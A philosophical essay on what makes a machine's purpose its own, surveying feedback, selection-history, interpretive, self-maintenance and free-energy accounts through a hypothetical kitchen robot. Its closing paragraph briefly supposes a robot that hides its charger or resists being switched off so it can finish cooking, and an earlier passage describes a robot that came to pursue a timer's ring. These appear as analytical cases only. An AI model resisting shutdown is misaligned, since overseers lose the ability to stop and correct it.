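In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) defined purpose by outward behaviour alone. They counted behaviour as purposeful if one can interpret it as directed at a final condition, such as contact with a target. They argued that reaching a goal takes *negative feedback*, in which the remaining error restrains or redirects the behaviour. Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that the idea grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime work on an unsuccessful device for predicting where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell arrived.

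By this definition, a torpedo that homes in on a ship is purposeful. A clock isn't, even though someone built it for a purpose, because its hands don't move towards any final condition. The behaviour must also be active, meaning that the object supplies the energy for it. This excludes a marble that rolls back to the bottom of a bowl after a push. A thermostat only switches energy that a boiler supplies, so strictly only the thermostat and boiler together count as purposeful.

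Feedback can also prevent a system from achieving its purpose. A machine that follows a moving lamp may overshoot, receive a stronger signal to turn back, and overshoot further on the other side until it misses the lamp altogether. Rosenblueth and colleagues saw the same pattern in patients with cerebellar disease, whose hands swing more and more widely as they lift a glass of water to their mouths.

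They also ranked purposeful behaviour by how much prediction it involves. An amoeba only follows the source of a stimulus, while a cat runs towards where a mouse will be. A kitchen robot that reaches ahead of an egg rolling along the worktop would rank with the cat.

This account shows how a goal can guide behaviour without any cause that lies in the future. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* similarly connects negative feedback with a scientifically acceptable part of the old notion of final causes. Behaviour directed at a missing goal is harder to explain. If the customer has thrown away the saucepan, the robot may go on looking for it, but no signal can come back from it. One could answer that the robot compares what it sees with a stored description of a saucepan, but that test would depend on the robot's internal organisation, which Rosenblueth and colleagues had deliberately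 left out.

Feedback also doesn't establish whose goal a machine is pursuing. Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful" because homing is part of how it works, but the navy chose the target. The philosopher Hans Jonas made this objection in *The Phenomenon of Life* (1966). He argued that cybernetics, the study of control and feedback that grew from the 1943 paper, confused serving a purpose with having one.

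### What a thing was selected for

Larry Wright proposed in 1973 that a thing's function is the effect that explains why the thing is there. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because hearts pump blood. Other philosophers, including Ruth Millikan, tied functions to a history of selection. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) outlines their view that natural selection determines what the heart is there for.

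Wright's version counts too many effects as functions. Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, gives the example of a leak in a gas hose that persists because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it. The leak is there because of what it does, but poisoning people doesn't seem to be its function. Butlin therefore follows the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who holds that only certain kinds of history, including natural selection and learning from feedback, give something a function.

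Training seems to fit the pattern of natural selection. The effects of a system's outputs determine which of its features survive, just as the effects of a trait determine how common it becomes in a population. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) likewise argues that a configuration of weights gets its function from its role in reducing prediction error, and *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) holds that training history can determine what counts as success for a language model.

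As Butlin says, the analogy is imperfect because selection changes a population, while training changes a single system. Gradient descent also calculates which small change would reduce the loss, rather than selecting among variants. Reinforcement learning is closer to selection, because the learner tries an action and the outcome strengthens or weakens it. But in both cases, past effects explain why the weights are as they are, which is all the theory requires.

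A thing's function can also change. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) gives the example of Play-Doh, which started as a wallpaper cleaner and is now a toy. By the same reasoning, a language model that began by predicting text may have gained another function in later training.

Butlin distinguishes functions from goals. AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, learned to label pictures of pandas "panda". Its labels had no influence on which picture came next, so it has a function but pursues no goal. To have a goal, a system must have learned to choose outputs for what they lead to. DQN, which learned to play Atari games, did this by adjusting its estimate Q of each action's value in proportion to an error:

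$$R+\gamma\,Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

R is the reward for taking action a in state s, and a′ is the best action in the next state, s′. Suppose the kitchen robot gets a reward of 1 for boiling water and 0 for filling the kettle, and γ is 0.9. Once its estimated value for boiling is 1, the error for filling the kettle is 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, so the value of filling rises, and the robot learns to fill the kettle because that lets it boil water.

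A thermostat fails this test because it never learned anything. Butlin also excludes most systems that solve bandit problems, since pulling an arm doesn't change the state of the environment. But a meta-learner trained on bandits seems to meet Butlin's standard. It tries an arm because the result becomes an input that improves its later choices, and the outer loop strengthened the behaviour for that reason.

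The test concerns how behaviour arose, so a reinforcement learner keeps its goals after engineers freeze its weights, while a network that learned from examples to imitate it perfectly would have none. Butlin denied that language models trained only on text have goals, but a model that has also learned from rewards over long tasks could pass the test. His later paper *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* adds that reinforcement learners may even act for reasons if they use a model of their environment to search ahead.

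The emphasis on history has the strange consequence that two identical systems can differ in whether they have a purpose. Donald Davidson imagined a *Swampman*, an exact copy of a person formed by a physical fluke. Swampman has no evolutionary past, so his heart has no function, and Butlin accepts that he would not at first be an agent. A kitchen robot that came together by chance would likewise have no purpose, even though it would cook just as well as the original.

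Judged by its selection history, the robot that came to pursue the ringing of the oven timer still has the function of making dishes. The maker's program rewarded finished dishes, and the ringing only accompanied them, so training preserved the robot's habits because they produced dishes. A selection history can therefore supply a standard by which the robot malfunctions, even when that standard differs from the goal the robot has acquired.

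A system shaped by a trainer's selection may still have purposes of its own. Shepherds bred sheepdogs to herd for the shepherds' own ends, for example, but the urge to herd seems to belong to the dog.

### A goal relative to an observer

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways to predict what something will do: from its physical make-up, from what it was designed to do, and from the beliefs and desires it would be reasonable for it to have. He called the third the *intentional stance*. In Dennett's view, having beliefs and desires is nothing more than being a system whose behaviour can be predicted well in this way.

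Richard Sutton applied this idea to goals in a 2016 essay. In *Rich Sutton*, Matuschak summarises his view that a goal lies in the relationship between a system and an observer. Someone who lives in a house does best to think of the thermostat as trying to keep the rooms warm, while a technician repairing it does better to think about its parts. According to *sutton2020john*, a set of notes on a 2020 paper by Sutton, he defines a goal-achieving system as one that is more usefully understood through its outcomes than through its mechanisms.

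This definition makes it harder for Sutton to deny flatly, as he did in 2025, that language models have goals. Someone predicting a chatbot's reply may learn more by considering what it is trying to do than by studying its billions of parameters.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend the point to agency as a whole. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. They argue that an observer can't apply any of these without first making a choice:

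- **Boundary.** A person who feels her way with a stick might or might not include the stick. In a learning program, one might count the whole neural network as the agent, or only its last few layers.
- **Source of action.** Whether a causal model contains an agent depends on which variables someone put into it.
- **Goal.** A thermostat stuck at 20° could have the goal of setting the temperature to 20°, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. If the reward is always zero, every possible behaviour is optimal, so behaviour alone never determines a reward.
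- **Adaptation.** A policy that always gives the same response to the same input is adaptive if any change of output counts, and fixed if only a change of the rule counts.

Abel and colleagues call such a set of choices a *reference frame*, by analogy with physics. They present a philosophical argument and leave a formal definition and proof to later work. They also call the choices arbitrary, which goes further than the analogy supports. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it from the train or the platform, but once we choose, there is a right answer. Some frames for purposes are also better than others. If we attribute to a working thermostat the goal of keeping the room at 20°, we can correctly predict that it will turn the heating on when someone opens a window. Attributing a goal to the broken thermostat lets us predict nothing beyond what we already know from its being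 stuck.

Describing the kitchen robot as having goals may be useful only while we don't fully understand how it works. If engineers came to understand every step of its computation, they might no longer need that description. If having goals depends on the description being useful, the robot would then lose its goals without changing at all. Dennett answered that a being who predicted everything from physics would still miss a real pattern, because many different mechanisms could all lead to dinner.

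On this account, there is no further fact about whether a goal is truly the robot's own, and the same is true for people. Dennett argued that human purposes are derived too, because natural selection shaped us much as engineers shape machines.

### Keeping itself in existence

Jonas thought that organisms differ from machines in a way that doesn't depend on an observer's interpretation. A stone stays as it is if nothing disturbs it, but an organism lasts only as long as it keeps taking in matter and energy and rebuilding itself. Its existence depends on what it does, so Jonas concluded that even the simplest living thing has a stake in its own survival.

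Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela described such a system as *autopoietic*, or self-producing, meaning that its processes continually make the components that carry them out. Varela originally kept purpose out of this theory, but in *Life after Kant* (2002), he and Andreas Weber connected self-production with Kant's natural ends and Jonas's view of life.

Ezequiel Di Paolo pointed out in 2005 that self-production either continues or stops, which doesn't explain how things can go better or worse for an organism that is still alive. He therefore added *adaptivity*, the capacity to detect a drift towards the limits of survival and act against it. A bacterium that swims towards sugar while it still has reserves is adaptive in this sense.

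Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde turned these ideas into a definition of agency in 2009. An agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings, is the source of its interactions with them, and regulates those interactions by norms that come from its own activity. Abel and colleagues took their conditions largely from this definition to show that each depends on the observer. A defender of the definition can reply that nobody has to choose a boundary for a bacterium, since it builds its own membrane. That reply doesn't extend to a neural network, which doesn't build or repair the chips it runs on.

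A meta-learner fails this test because its weights stay on the disk whether it does its task well or badly. Heylighen calls language models *allopoietic*, meaning that they produce something other than themselves, in this case answers for their users. A robot that drives to its charger comes a little closer to passing because it maintains its own energy supply, but its motors and chips still come from a factory.

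### From rewards back to chemistry

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, reach a similar conclusion by asking where rewards come from. An engineer supplies a machine's reward, but an animal may find food rewarding because its blood sugar has fallen below a *set point*, a level that the body tends to restore. Evolution explains why the body has that set point. But it works only on things that already survive and reproduce with inherited variation, so it can't explain how the first of them arose. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) describes a related limit, that selection history can explain what the states of an organised system represent but not how such organisation began.

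Hamidi and Deacon object to ending the regress with a molecule that copies itself, such as RNA, because its appearance by chance would be nearly a miracle and the information in it would be useless without a system to read it. Structures that form spontaneously, such as a candle flame, don't solve the problem either. A flame consumes its wax as fast as it can, whereas an organism works to preserve the conditions it depends on.

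Their solution is *autogenesis*, a theory that Deacon developed in earlier work. Its simplest model resembles a virus that needs no host:

1. Two catalysts each speed up the production of the other. By itself, this reaction would continue until it used up its raw materials or the catalysts drifted apart.
2. Other molecules assemble themselves into a closed shell. By itself, this would stop when the supply of those molecules ran out.
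3. The catalytic reaction makes the shell molecules as a by-product, so shells form most easily where the catalysts are concentrated.
4. A shell closes around some of the catalysts. It holds them together and shuts out raw materials, so the reaction stops.
5. If something breaks the shell, the catalysts meet fresh materials. The reaction starts again and makes a new shell.

Each process alone would destroy the conditions it needs to continue, but each also limits the other. This pattern of mutual limits lasts through cycles of damage and repair, even as molecules come and go. If the contents of a broken shell form more than one copy, the pattern can pass to each of them. Hamidi and Deacon think that molecules such as DNA took over storing the pattern only later, so the system that reads the information came before the molecule that carries it.

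They call this unit an *autogen*. It can succeed or fail at persisting, and its own activity sets that standard. They argue that an engineered reward gives a machine norms that are "borrowed, not generated". Adding a reward for curiosity or empowerment only replaces one human-designed objective with another. They concede that they haven't shown how an autogenic process could work in a brain, and they consider the autogen's minimal agency necessary but not sufficient for human agency.

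### Does a borrowed purpose stay borrowed?

People didn't choose their drives either. If every purpose that came from outside is borrowed, then hunger is borrowed from evolution. Hamidi and Deacon could answer that evolution has no purposes, and that hunger keeps the hungry animal alive, while a reward for cooking benefits the customer. Whether a purpose is borrowed would then depend on whom it serves, not where it came from. But a mother's care serves her child, and sometimes she dies protecting the child, yet it would be odd to call her care borrowed. A salmon that dies after spawning raises the same difficulty, because its behaviour preserves its line and not itself.

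The regress also doesn't show that only living things can have purposes. Rosenblueth and colleagues remarked that "the ultimate model of a cat is of course another cat", even one synthesised in a laboratory. People would have made such a cat, but it would still grow, heal and look for food on its own account. Hamidi and Deacon themselves describe autogenesis as a recipe that people could engineer, possibly in some other material. Their argument counts against reward as a source of purpose, but it doesn't rule out purpose in built systems that maintain themselves.

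Self-maintenance would not make all of such a system's goals its own. Suppose the maker built a kitchen robot that produced and repaired all its own parts, and rewarded it for making soup. By Hamidi and Deacon's test, persisting would be the robot's own purpose, but making soup would still be the maker's. The theory would need something more to explain how making soup could become the robot's own purpose, as a person sometimes comes to adopt the purpose of a dull job. The theory also needs to explain the many human purposes that have little to do with staying alive.

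It is also unclear why anything should have a reason to persist. One can call it success when an autogen re-forms and failure when it doesn't, but a tumour also sustains itself and spreads, and nobody concludes that it ought to. A patient in great pain may see no reason to go on living even as her body heals its wounds. Jonas attributed a kind of concern to every organism, which would make failure bad for the organism itself. Hamidi and Deacon can't appeal to such concern, because they separate agency from consciousness and sentience. Their model supplies a standard that doesn't depend on a designer, but it leaves open whether anything matters to the system that meets that standard.

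### Giving a machine bodily needs

Some researchers derive an agent's reward from its bodily needs. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, which Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin set out in 2014, the agent has internal variables such as temperature and blood sugar. Each variable h_i has a set point h_i*. The agent's *drive* measures how far the variables are from their set points, and its reward is the amount by which the drive falls:

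$$D(H_t)=\Big(\sum_i |h_i^*-h_{i,t}|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}\qquad r_t=D(H_t)-D(H_{t+1})$$

The exponents n and m determine how sharply the drive grows. Suppose a robot's only need is to keep its battery charge at 0.8, with n = 2 and m = 1. Charging from 0.2 to 0.4 lowers the drive from 0.36 to 0.16, which gives a reward of 0.20. Charging from 0.6 to 0.8 gives a reward of only 0.04, and charging from 0.8 to 1.0 gives a reward of -0.04. The value of electricity therefore depends on the robot's current charge, as the value of food depends on how hungry an animal is.

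Over unlimited time, the discounted rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t=D(H_0)-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t D(H_{t+1}).$$

The starting drive is fixed, so an agent that maximises this reward keeps its future drive as low as possible, giving more weight to the near future. Without discounting, the total reward over a finite period would depend only on the drive at the start and the end. An agent that went hungry for a month and then ate its fill would get as much reward as one that ate every day.

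Keramati and Gutkin compared their model with a 1980 experiment on rats. Each day the rats received a signal and then an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. After several days, they had learned to counteract the cooling as soon as the signal came, and their temperature fell less. When the signal came without alcohol, their temperature rose above normal. A simulated learner that earned rewards by the formula showed the same pattern. It learned to warm itself in advance because this kept its temperature closer to normal later.

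This explains how a need can lead an agent to act before the need arises. The purpose still comes from the programmer, who chooses a homeostatic robot's set points and exponents. Hamidi and Deacon also doubt that a single number can represent bodily needs. If an animal gathers as much food as it can while keeping its risk of death within a limit, it has the same kind of preference as the restaurant owner with the limit on fires, and no reward can express it.

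### Free energy and the dark room

The neuroscientist Karl Friston has proposed a more general principle. According to his *free energy principle*, organisms persist by keeping their *surprise* low, where surprise is high for observations that are improbable for that kind of organism. A fish out of water, for example, is in a highly surprising state. An organism can't calculate surprise directly, so it reduces a related quantity:

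$$F=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[q(x)\,\|\,p(x\mid o)\big]-\ln p(o)$$

Here o is what the organism observes, x is the hidden state of the world, p is the organism's model of how the two are related, and q is its current beliefs about x. The first term measures how far these beliefs are from the best conclusions the model allows. The last term, −ln p(o), is the surprise. Since the first term is never negative, free energy is never less than surprise. An organism can lower its free energy by changing its beliefs, or by acting so that it observes what its model predicts.

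If organisms only tried to minimize surprise, it seems they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them. Friston, Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark answered this *dark room* objection in 2012 by arguing that surprise is relative to a model, and that an animal's model includes expectations about the life it leads. An animal that expects to eat and move around would find a dark room more and more surprising as it got hungrier.

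Suppose the kitchen robot's model gives a lit kitchen a probability of 95% and a dark one 5%. The surprise is 0.05 for a lit kitchen and 3.0 for a dark one, so the robot turns on the lamp. If the probabilities were reversed, it would turn the lamp off. The prior expectations play the role that a reward function plays in other systems.

The answer removes the objection, but it uses "expectation" in an unusual sense. Ordinary expectations change with experience. If the robot's did, a month in a house without electricity would teach it to expect darkness, and it would stop looking for lamps. To keep looking, it needs an expectation that such evidence doesn't change, which is effectively a preference. Evolution and development could have fixed such expectations in animals, but a robot's programmer has to fix them or design the process that does. The free energy principle describes how a purpose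 could guide perception and action together, but a robot built on it still gets its purpose from its programmer, as a robot with a reward does.

### What would count as evidence

Someone who accepted the feedback account would check whether the robot corrects its movement after a disturbance. Without knowing who built the robot, she could move the pan while the robot was reaching for it, put a chair in the way, and see whether the robot still reached the pan by a different route. If it completed the original movement and closed its hand on nothing, that would count against its having a purpose.

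On the selection account, watching a robot can't establish whether it has a purpose of its own, because two robots can behave alike and have different histories. An investigator would look in the training records to find out which outcomes were rewarded, and whether the learning method credited earlier actions for the later results they made possible.

Under the interpretive account, we could test whether the robot has a goal by comparing two forecasters' predictions of what it will do in unfamiliar kitchens. One forecaster would know only the robot's supposed goal, and the other only its past movements. If the first predicted clearly better, that would be evidence that the robot has the goal. The result might change if the second forecaster had a faster computer or a full description of the network's circuits, and the interpretive account implies that it should.

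Evidence for self-maintenance is the easiest to misread. A robot that hides its charger or resists being switched off may only be making sure that it can finish cooking dinner, as we would expect from hypothetical necessity. The test is whether the robot's own organisation breaks down when it stops acting. A bacterium falls apart when its metabolism stops, whereas a robot that stops cooking will still be intact when someone switches it on a year later.
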